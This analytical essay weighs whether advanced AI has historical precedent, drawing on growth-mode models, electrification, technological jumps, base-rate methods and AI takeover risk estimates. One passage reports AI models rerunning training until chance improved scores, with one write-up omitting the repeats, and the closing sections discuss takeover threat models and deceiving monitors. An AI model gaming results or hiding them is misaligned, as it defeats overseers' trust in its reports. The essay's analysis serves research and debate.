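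Huawei doesn't have enough chips. American export controls keep it from using the best factories, and it is very short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this type as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much by 2028.

American companies have the opposite problem. They can buy the chips but wait years for a connection to the grid, so many are building their own gas-fired power stations. SpaceX put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, suggest that China's power build-out could help it narrow the gap for this reason. They could be right once Huawei can make enough chips, since extra electricity is of little use to an AI developer without them.

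Ability doesn't track computing power very closely either. In October 2026 the best open-weight model for hacking came from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is a small lag for a country with so much less computing power. One reason is that matching an existing model takes less computation as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a developer six or seven months behind needs only a little over half as much.

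### Will demand keep climbing?

The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025 and about 3% of the world's electricity. It expects AI-focused data centres to triple their use. Other trends, including electric cars and air conditioning, are also raising electricity demand. The IEA expects total electricity use to grow by 3.6% a year to 2030, about 50% faster than in the previous decade, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. Epoch AI thinks AI alone could have more than 100 gigawatts of capacity by then.

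Amory Lovins, an energy analyst who has argued for efficiency since the 1970s, thinks such forecasts are often much too high. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry said information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. People believed it, and investors built hundreds of unneeded power stations. Data centres still use only about 6% of the country's electricity.

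Lovins argues that forecasters are making the same mistake again. They treat local booms, such as the one in northern Virginia, as national trends, and they count projects that developers have proposed but may never build. By February 2025, the Texas grid operator had requests to connect 99 billion watts of new demand, more than the state's record peak load. Forecasters also have to multiply the future demand for AI by the energy per unit of AI, and both are highly uncertain. Lovins thinks efficiency is improving about fourfold a year, so even a small error about how long that will last makes a large difference to the forecast.

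At least one recent forecast supports Lovins. Brookings repeats an estimate that data centres' electricity use could approach 1,050 terawatt-hours by 2026, nearly twice what Gartner now expects. Lovins also mentions a McKinsey projection that data-centre loads would grow by 441% between 2023 and 2030. Applying that growth to his own figure for 2023 gives about 1,900 terawatt-hours, twice the IEA's forecast.

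His predictions about growth have held up for the world but not so far for the United States. He expected data centres to account for 5% to 10% of the growth in world electricity use up to 2030. In 2025 they added 70 terawatt-hours, while the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts world growth at 3%, or roughly 830 terawatt-hours, so their share was about 8%. He thought a quarter was plausible for the United States, but the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* found that data centres accounted for around half of the country's growth in 2025. One year could be unusual, but he wrote that same year that growth from AI had hardly shown up in American statistics.

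The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lovins mainly worries about who pays if utilities build power stations for data centres that never open, which is a real risk even if demand doubles. The IEA also thinks shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections have made the highest near-term forecasts less likely.

AI's effect on the rest of the economy could matter more than the electricity it uses. If AI makes people richer, they will travel, build and buy more. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. At today's level of demand, that would be 6 to 24 exajoules, compared with 3.4 exajoules for 950 terawatt-hours of electricity. But the IEA also thinks that known uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, for example by running factories more efficiently. So we don't know whether AI would raise or lower energy demand overall.

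### A few years against sixteen thousand

AI's electricity use is growing quickly, as we would expect if the demand argument were right. This is weak evidence for the argument, because the energy use of any successful new technology starts near zero and grows quickly for a while. The electricity used by televisions also grew this way, without changing the long-run trend much.

Conclusions drawn from a few years can also depend on which years are chosen. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world's data centres had used only about 6% more energy in 2018 than in 2010, although their computing had grown more than sixfold. Somebody who studied only those eight years would have concluded that computing could grow enormously with almost no extra energy, the opposite of what they would conclude from the years since 2023. Much of the earlier saving came from moving work out of small,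 wasteful server rooms into large, efficient data centres, which companies could do only once. The present boom may also depend on temporary conditions, such as investors' willingness to pay for it.

The growth of the last few years can't last. If the largest training run drew 100 million watts in 2025 and that figure kept growing 2.2-fold a year, a single run would need the whole generating capacity of the United States by about 2037. The 15% annual growth that Nachtrieb and Smith project would reach the same kind of limit later. We can't tell from the data so far whether AI's energy use will level off at 2% of the world's electricity or at 20%.

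Another difference is that Morris's series measures all the energy people use, over centuries. AI's 4 watts per person are about 0.2% of today's world average, far too little to show up given his 20% margin of error. To continue the pattern, AI would have to raise total energy use per person for decades. In the United States, which has more AI data centres than any other country, energy use per person was still below its 1979 peak when the AI boom began.

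## Has technological progress of this kind happened before?

Every important technology is new in some way. Before 1858 nobody had sent a message across the Atlantic faster than a ship could carry it, and before 1945 nobody had destroyed a city with a single bomb. So we can test the claim that nothing like machine intelligence has ever happened only once somebody says which feature of it is supposed to be new.

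"Of this kind" could refer to how fast AI makes the economy grow, how many industries it changes or how suddenly it arrives. Earlier technologies did all of these things to some extent, so we can compare AI with them. Other people mean something about the machines themselves: that they do cognitive work, that anybody can copy them cheaply, or that they can improve their own design.

### Foraging, farming and industry

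A growth mode is a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three such modes. He treated the earlier growth of animal brains as a kind of mode too.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Times faster than the mode before |
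|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | about 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 |

In the model that Hanson prefers, industry doubles the world economy's output every 6.3 years, a rate nobody has seen. Industry and farming help each other in this model, so the change from farming to industry is slow and was only half complete in 2020. In a simpler model he also fitted, which just adds the modes together, industry doubles output every 15 years.

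To predict the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will be faster than industry by about the same factor as in earlier changes:

- 6.3 years is about 329 weeks
- 329 ÷ 144, the factor between farming and industry, = 2.3 weeks
- 329 ÷ 246, the factor between foraging and farming, = 1.3 weeks

If a faster growth mode is possible, the world economy might double every week or two, and Hanson thinks the change could come within a century. The simpler model gives a doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years. In a June 1998 message called *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he had given a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of another version of the paper, he writes that history only "weakly suggests" a new mode.

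His dates for the next change vary even more. Depending on what he assumes the modes have in common, his preferred model gives 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120. The first two had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000.

Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth. Since 2000, however, that model has overestimated growth. Its parameters imply that output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, while Open Philanthropy finds that it doubled.

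The estimated doubling time for foragers depends on very little data. Only two of the 54 points in Hanson's series are earlier than 10,000 BCE. The first is about 10,000 people two million years ago, and the second is about half a million people at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, which he dated to 750,000 BCE. The population doubled 5.6 times between these points, or about once every 220,000 years. The earliest possible date for the second point would give 177,000 years, and the latest 266,000. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson agrees that the data for foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

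There are also too few past changes to generalize from. Even if we count growth in brain size, which isn't economic output, the growth mode has changed only three times. That number also depends on which curve Hanson fits. The simpler model needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which Hanson finds hard to identify.

Perhaps growth sped up continuously as the economy got bigger, rather than passing through separate modes. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20, with the latest taking more than 20. Most of this list looks like steady acceleration, but the last fifty years don't fit. The early entries are also uncertain. If economists have overestimated output in the year 0 by a factor of two, it doubled twice by the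 year 1000 instead of once.

Curves that accelerate like this reach infinity on a definite date. Hanson's best-fitting curve of this kind reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for his own models. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, with the world's population at a little over eight billion.

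A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* who has built his own growth model thinks the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no better than informal discussion. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, says it is unclear whether to rely on the long acceleration or the recent slowdown. That seems right for predictions, but economists agree that growth is far faster now than a thousand years ago, so a large acceleration would not in itself be new.

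### When would an acceleration be a break with the past?

Christiano has a test for whether AI speeds up growth gradually or abruptly. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. If output doubles within one year without first having doubled within four years, the speed-up was abrupt.

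He isn't very sure which will happen. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raises his estimate for the abrupt case from 30% to between 40% and 50%, and says the outcome depends on whether AI can fully replace human workers.

- If AI's output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 1 unit to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, the total rose from about 1.01 to 2, so it had almost exactly doubled, and any growth in human output makes up the difference.
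- If AI's output grows tenfold every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 0.125 units to 1.25. In the four years before that, the total had risen by only an eighth.

So the answer turns on whether AI's output grows by more or less than about threefold a year.

We can apply the same test to earlier changes if we adjust it for how slowly economies used to grow. World output now doubles about every 20 years, so Christiano's periods of four years and one year are a fifth and a twentieth of the usual doubling time. For a farming economy that doubles every 909 years, the equivalent periods are about 180 years and 45 years. The industrial revolution was gradual by this test, because on Christiano's list output doubled in about 100 years up to 1860, before it first doubled in 40.

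The change from foraging to farming, by contrast, looks abrupt. For foragers, the two periods are about 45,000 and 11,000 years. In Hanson's model, output never doubled within 45,000 years until farming arrived, and then it doubled about every 900 years. This is a precedent for the kind of change Christiano thinks is slightly less likely than not. However, the gradual precedent is better documented. With only two data points before 10,000 BCE, nobody could tell whether foragers' growth had been speeding up for tens of thousands of years before farming.

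Yudkowsky expects AI to fail Christiano's test because he thinks growth could stay near 5% a year until an AI becomes powerful enough to take over, so people would get no warning from economic output. Christiano thinks somewhat weaker AI would already have raised output a lot by then. They disagree about whether companies would find profitable uses for AI before it became dangerous, and growth statistics can't settle that.

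### How electricity reached the factory

Economists more often look for precedents among general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which people use across most of the economy and which lead to further inventions. These usually took a long time to raise productivity much. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830 and made its largest contribution after 1850.

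The best-known case is electricity, because of a short paper the economist Paul David published in 1990. Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, yet by 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!). The motors' share reached 78% by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one (Devine, 1983).

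Factory layouts designed for steam explain much of the delay. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which turned shafts and belts throughout the building, and HNN describes how owners stacked several floors around it to keep the machines close. When owners first added electric motors, they kept the shafts and used each motor to turn a section that drove a group of machines. This system, called group drive, saved little. The large gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor. They could then put up light, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the whole plant.

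But new factories were expensive, and the old ones still worked. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) gives this as the main reason electrification started slowly, along with the price of electricity, which fell substantially only after 1914. For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

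Changes in the labor market also contributed to the surge. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s hourly wages, after inflation, were 50% to 70% higher than ten years before. Employers became more selective in hiring and kept workers for longer, which suited electrified factories, where one careless person could disrupt the whole line. David and Wright believe that electrification and these labor market changes together made the decade extraordinary. They also worry that economists have called too many things general-purpose technologies, from waterwheels to lasers, for all of them to have been separate revolutions.

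Even this surge was small by Christiano's standard. Productivity across the private economy rose by about 22% in ten years, or 2% a year. If AI follows electricity closely, we should expect a long wait and then a decade or two of faster growth, but nothing close to output doubling in four years.

### Is AI a "normal" technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI. By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI as a tool, as fast as organisations can change, and they reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They use David's factories to argue that better AI models don't transform an industry until somebody builds useful products from them and firms reorganise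 their work around those products. They expect this to take decades.

If AI took as long as factory motors did, counting from GPT-3 in 2020, it would reach a comparable share of its possible uses in 2065. But several of the reasons for the delay apply less to AI. Using a chatbot doesn't require tearing down a building, and the internet already reaches most offices. The strongest part of the comparison is the need to reorganise work. For example, a hospital can buy an AI system in a week but may take years to decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

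The AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much faster change. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems that automate AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. Scott Alexander and the group replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argue that people are already adopting AI quickly, often without waiting for their employers to approve it. They also think slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't stop AI from speeding up its own development, because that would happen inside AI companies, which are keen to use it and don't need anyone's permission.

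This second argument is hard to answer from the history of electricity, because factory owners had old buildings to protect, while AI companies have strong reasons to rebuild how they work. A good enough AI could also do some of the reorganising that other firms find slow. But even a very capable AI would need patients for a clinical trial and time to see whether a drug harmed them.

The two sides later wrote a joint article, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025). They agree that AI will have at least as much economic impact as the internet, that it will probably still fail at some routine tasks through 2029, and that governments should prevent AI companies from running self-improving systems without outside monitoring. They also agree that if AI as capable as people at everything arrived and spread in the near future, it wouldn't be a normal technology.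 Much of their dispute is therefore about whether and when such AI will exist, which we can't learn from the history of factories.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 rebuttal that does not accept the truce, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be right, but people also enjoy stories about the end of the world, and the appeal of either view is not evidence about AI.

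By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were calling AI "transformative". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what it can do. They criticise both people who think superintelligence would remove all such limits and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, they accept that slow clinical trials would hold back AI-designed drugs, and ask how to make the trials faster.

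That is a more useful question than whether AI is normal, but it makes the precedent less informative. If institutions can be reformed, the forty-year delay in the factories was partly a choice, and AI's delay could be much shorter or longer. Kapoor and colleagues now also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure it.

### Sudden jumps

A technology can also break with the past by jumping ahead of its earlier trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 37 technological trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of travel across the Atlantic and the temperature at which materials superconduct. They measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If the record for bridge length usually rose by 1 metre a year, a bridge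 50 metres longer than any before it would be a 50-year jump.

Grace and colleagues found ten events that clearly advanced a trend by more than a century's worth of progress. One was the *Great Eastern*, the ship from Alexander's story about the Victorian scientist. The others included the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and a superconductor discovered in 1987. About a third of the trends had at least one jump of this size. That share is probably too high for technology in general, because they mostly studied trends in which somebody already suspected a jump.

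Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps in technological progress. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki weighed about 4.7 tonnes and released as much energy as 21,000 tonnes of TNT, about 4,500 times the bomb's weight. The best chemical explosives were less than twice as powerful as TNT, so the energy released per kilogram rose at least 2,000-fold. AI Impacts estimates that this equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, which implies that explosives had been improving by only about 0.1% a year.

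The jump in explosive power with nuclear weapons came from a new physical process, since splitting a nucleus releases vastly more energy than rearranging the atoms in a molecule. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the first bombs were so expensive. Nuclear energy didn't noticeably change the trend in world energy use either, and today it supplies only about 9% of the world's electricity. The *Great Eastern* is an even better warning, since it lost money and nobody built a longer ship for about forty years.

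Sudden jumps have happened before, including one equal to several thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but a jump on one measure often did little to the others. A new AI model could do much better on a mathematics test without a similar jump in its economic effect. A small economic effect isn't always reassuring, though, because the atomic bomb changed war and diplomacy within weeks while barely affecting economic statistics.

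### Cognitive work and cheap copies

Machines have done cognitive work for a long time. "Computer" was once a job title, and a person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to calculate an artillery shell's path. ENIAC did it in about 30 seconds, 2,400 times faster. The people who had done this work found other jobs, because ENIAC could do almost nothing else.

A machine that can do nearly all cognitive work might be new. The closest precedent is the replacement of muscle power by engines. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, because there was hardly any work left that a horse did better than a tractor or a truck. People, unlike horses, could move from lifting and digging to work that required thought. If AI could do that work as well, it isn't obvious where they would move next. This would be a difference from the industrial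 revolution, but it depends on AI getting good at almost everything, including the parts of a job that are hard to describe.

Copying isn't new either. Printers have copied books cheaply since the 15th century, a farmer's wheat makes dozens of copies of itself each year, and software has cost almost nothing to copy for decades. But a copied AI system would have skill as well as knowledge, unlike a book about surgery, which can't perform an operation.

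A copied AI model would still need hardware to run on. If we accept Shulman's rough guess that one H100 chip matches a brain, the Colossus 2 data centre could run about 1.1 million brain-equivalents at a time. Each would use about 850 watts and about $32,000 worth of buildings and equipment. Running another million would require another data centre, however easily the company could copy the files.

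Even so, such a workforce could grow faster than any before it. The human population has never grown by much more than 2% a year, which doubles it in about 35 years, while the record for computing power at a single site has been doubling every seven months. Hanson cites the growth of computing hardware, which he found had been doubling every one to two years for decades, as a reason to take his next growth mode seriously. He adds that fast-growing parts of an economy nearly always slow down once the rest of the economy limits them. For AI, those limits could be electricity, chips or customers.

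### AI that improves AI

The last feature is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. A weak form of this has existed for a long time. Engineers in the 19th century used lathes to make the parts for more accurate lathes, and chip designers have long used each generation of computers to design the next. Neither process led to runaway improvement, partly because people still did the inventing.

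Whether it speeds up depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. Suppose the first takes 12 months:

- If each improvement makes the next one 20% quicker, they take 12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so on. Any number of them would fit into 12 ÷ 0.2 = 60 months, until something else got in the way.
- If good ideas get harder to find and each improvement takes 20% longer than the last, they take 12 months, 14.4, 17.3 and so on. AI is still improving itself, but progress slows down.

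AI research would break with precedent if AI did it well enough to keep shortening the steps without people. Showing that AI helps with the research isn't enough to establish such a break.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to test this directly by asking two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way to train a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI system had seen the paper describing that method or had access to the internet. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and had to do everything itself, from thinking of ideas to analysing the experiments.

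Neither model came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for this, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't work at all. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, so a person would have to check everything.

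Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper during training. They still didn't match its results, and neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text. This suggests that the models struggle both to come up with research ideas and to carry them out.

The experiment covers only one problem, and the comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage. Owen and Bye chose a human method that had worked, out of many that people must have tried and abandoned. A human team given the same problem and 3,000 hours might well have failed too. But Kapoor and colleagues report a similar result in their own tests, where expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. They think AI is improving much faster on tasks where success is easy to check than on open-ended ones.

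There is some evidence on the other side. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol could on its own carry out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, according to IT之家's *OpenAI称GPT-5.6 Sol可化身研究员，后训练Luna AI模型* (2026). Training a model with known methods is different from inventing better ones, though it is a large part of what AI companies do.

Google has described its AI progress in ways that are hard to reconcile. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI had automated some parts of it. The same month, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was starting recursive self-improvement, with researchers and models building the next version together, according to 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026). On 29 November, after Google had released four Gemini 4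 models in about five weeks, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Part of the explanation may be that they mean different things by "recursive self-improvement". Brin and Kavukcuoglu seem to count any AI that helps to build its successor, and Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs on its own. The researchers Gladstone AI interviewed, most of them from leading AI companies, expected recursive self-improvement to begin in the next 3 to 12 months, so they can't have been counting what Brin says has already begun.

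AI can also do most of one job without speeding up the whole project much. The share of Google's code changes that AI had mostly written rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Suppose writing code takes 30% of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 70% + 3% = 73% as long as before, so it goes about 1.4 times as fast. To make the whole project ten times as fast, the lab would also have to speed up nearly everything else, including the experiments, which need chips and electricity.

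The safety report is better evidence than the interviews, because Google wrote it to assess this risk, while executives have a reason to make a new product sound exciting. However, the report mostly describes work done before Argon's release, and Google's researchers have been able to use Argon since then.

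## What follows if nothing like it has happened before?

Suppose that AI able to do nearly all cognitive work, or to keep improving itself without people, would be the first thing of its kind. Some people conclude that it is unlikely. Others conclude that past trends are useless, that it is more dangerous than other technologies, or that nobody can predict anything about it. Some of these conclusions conflict. For example, if nobody can predict anything about such AI, nobody can know that it is unlikely or dangerous.

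### Is an event unlikely because it has never happened?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a paper critical of arguments that AI could destroy humanity, discusses the idea under the heading "Sixty Years Without Empirical Validation". How much can we learn from sixty years without such an event?

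The standard tool for estimating the chance of something that has never happened is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for somebody who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. He assumed that an event has the same chance in every trial, and that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. If the event has happened s times in n trials, its chance in the next trial is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If it has never happened in those n trials, its chance is 1 ÷ (n + 2).

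To get the chance over the next ten years, we first need the chance that all ten pass without the event:

- in the first year, the chance of no event is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)
- in the second, after one more year without it, the chance is (n + 2) ÷ (n + 3)
- by the tenth year, it is (n + 10) ÷ (n + 11)
- multiplying all ten together cancels nearly everything and leaves (n + 1) ÷ (n + 11)
- so the chance that the event does happen is 10 ÷ (n + 11)

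People usually date the start of AI research to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. That was 70 years ago, so the rule gives 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%. If we start counting 12,000 years ago, around the beginning of farming, it gives 10 ÷ 12,011, or 0.08%. Both calculations use the same fact, that nobody has built such a machine yet, but the answers differ by a factor of almost 150.

The 12% estimate has an obvious flaw. With n = 0, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, and no sensible person would have given the researchers of 1956 those odds. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* points out that the rule would also have put the odds of a nuclear war during 1950 at one in two, just after the Soviet Union became the second country with the bomb.

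Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps the method but lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. He applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more money. If the first-year chance is 1/N, the chance over the next ten years, after n years without success, is 10 ÷ (N + n + 9). Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. Davidson prefers values of N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central choice. From 2026, the formula gives these chances for the next ten years:

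| Start of the count | First-year chance 1/2 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 27% | 7.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1956 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 12,000 years ago | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.08% |

Davidson includes 2000 because computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable at about that time.

If we count from 1956 and use Davidson's central choice, seventy years of failure lower the chance of AGI within ten years only from 3.2% to 2.6%. The drop is small because somebody who expected to wait centuries shouldn't be surprised to have waited seventy years. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is unlikely soon. People who think the chance is tiny must be relying mostly on other reasons, which they could have given in 1956.

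The bottom row has a different problem, because it assumes that a year of early farming was as likely to produce AGI as a year with computers and a large AI industry. Davidson corrects for this by weighting each year by the world's population, its economic growth or its technological progress. The nearly 7,000 years between 5000 BC and 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 modern years. Even with Laplace's overoptimistic chance for the first year, the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 is between 3% and 5%.

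A year should count as a trial only if the event could have happened in it. *Limitations of Laplace's rule* gives the example of the Gherkin, a London skyscraper that couldn't have collapsed before anyone built it. An intelligence explosion needs AI that can do AI research, so most of the sixty years since Good's article were not trials. We can learn from them that such AI was hard to build, but very little about what would happen once somebody had built it.

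The length of a trial is another arbitrary choice. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. The chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 33% if we treat the past decade as one trial, and 48% if we treat it as ten one-year trials. The paper recommends t ÷ (T + t) for an event that hasn't happened in T years, where t is the period to forecast. For AI, with 70 years since 1956 and a ten-year forecast, that gives 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%, almost the same as before. With a long record, the unit of time matters little, but the starting date and the first guess still matter a great deal.

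Davidson also tried counting increases in computation, rather than years, as trials. That raised his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%, because he expected computation to grow quickly. His overall estimate in 2021 was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI was to the goal. His figure is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only how much effort has gone into AI since 1956 and that it hasn't yet succeeded. We now know much more than that, including that an AI system can finish a day's programming.

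### The reference-class problem

These disagreements about where to start counting are examples of the reference-class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class we put it in. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old lorry driver who swims every morning is to live to 80. The insurer could look at all 60-year-olds, lorry drivers, or people who swim every morning. Each group has a different death rate.

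Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the reference class problem affect several accounts of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. Philosophers often treat it as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* concludes that statistical methods can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. The insurer can check its predictions against thousands of drivers, but there will be only one first arrival of machine intelligence to check a prediction against.

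Davidson used several classes to choose his first-year chance. These are three of them, with the ten-year chances they imply from 2026 if we count from 1956:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build suggest a first-year chance between 1/3,000 and 1/50, which implies 0.3% to 8%.
- Technologies that transformed work and society suggest less than 1/130, which implies less than 5%.
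- Well-known mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170, which implies 4%.

He calls all these arguments fairly weak. The spread within the class he considers most informative is larger than the differences between the classes, so agreeing on a class wouldn't settle much.

The ranges become far wider for the question of whether AGI would be a catastrophe. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected dozens of possible base rates for the fifty years after AGI. Some of them are:

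| Reference class | What the figure measures | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 | 67% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.61% | 6.33% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills eight billion people | 0 | 0.104% |
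| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0 | 58.5% |

His estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines and interprets the classes. His averages span a narrower range, from 0.03% to 4%. The full range shows how much the answer depends on the method, and he doesn't offer it as an interval that probably contains the truth.

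He also gives a range of 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. These are mostly estimates of the share of people's resources that AGI would control, though they are easy to misread as the chance that AI takes over. That share could include AI systems that manage a large part of the economy to everybody's benefit, so 60% here isn't necessarily worse than 4% for extinction.

Laplace's difficulty also affects the figures for inventions, since no invention has yet caused human extinction. The lowest figure, 0.61%, comes from applying Freitas-Groff's starting assumption to 81 threatening inventions, none of which caused extinction. Laplace's rule would give 1 ÷ 83, or 1.2%, for the same 81. Switching from one standard starting assumption to the other therefore roughly doubles the estimated danger without any new evidence.

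Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what someone has to rely on to get a high or low number. This is a good defence, because it helps to know where people disagree. Those who think mainly about what humans did to other species will worry much more than those who think about asteroids.

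### How similar is similar enough?

Yudkowsky applies a stricter rule, that one thing can supply a base rate for another only if the two are "sufficiently similar". In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character called Humbali wants to use Moravec's estimate of the brain's computation as a base rate, and accuses Yudkowsky of arrogance for refusing. Yudkowsky replies that engineers building AI are too unlike evolution producing a brain. He makes the same point about energy with his 20-watt example.

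Elsewhere he states the rule more precisely, saying that comparing a new case with a class is only an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other. He accepts that people predict well when the cases really are alike, as when they use the dates they finished their Christmas shopping in past years to predict this year's.

Whether AI passes this test depends on what we want to predict. Steam engines and electric motors are far more like each other than like AI in what they can do. But AI may fit the class quite well if we want to predict how long a hospital will take to reorganise its work around new equipment.

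In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay published in January 2026, James Miller divides the danger of superintelligence into thirteen risks and finds precedents for each, rather than looking for one precedent for the whole. For the risk that a more capable minority takes control, he uses Pizarro, who captured the Inca emperor with a few hundred Spaniards and then ruled through the empire's own institutions. He also uses Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges while feeding false readings to the people monitoring them. For the risk that a system with a narrow goal seizes resources, one of his examples is a tumour that redirects the body's blood supply to itself.

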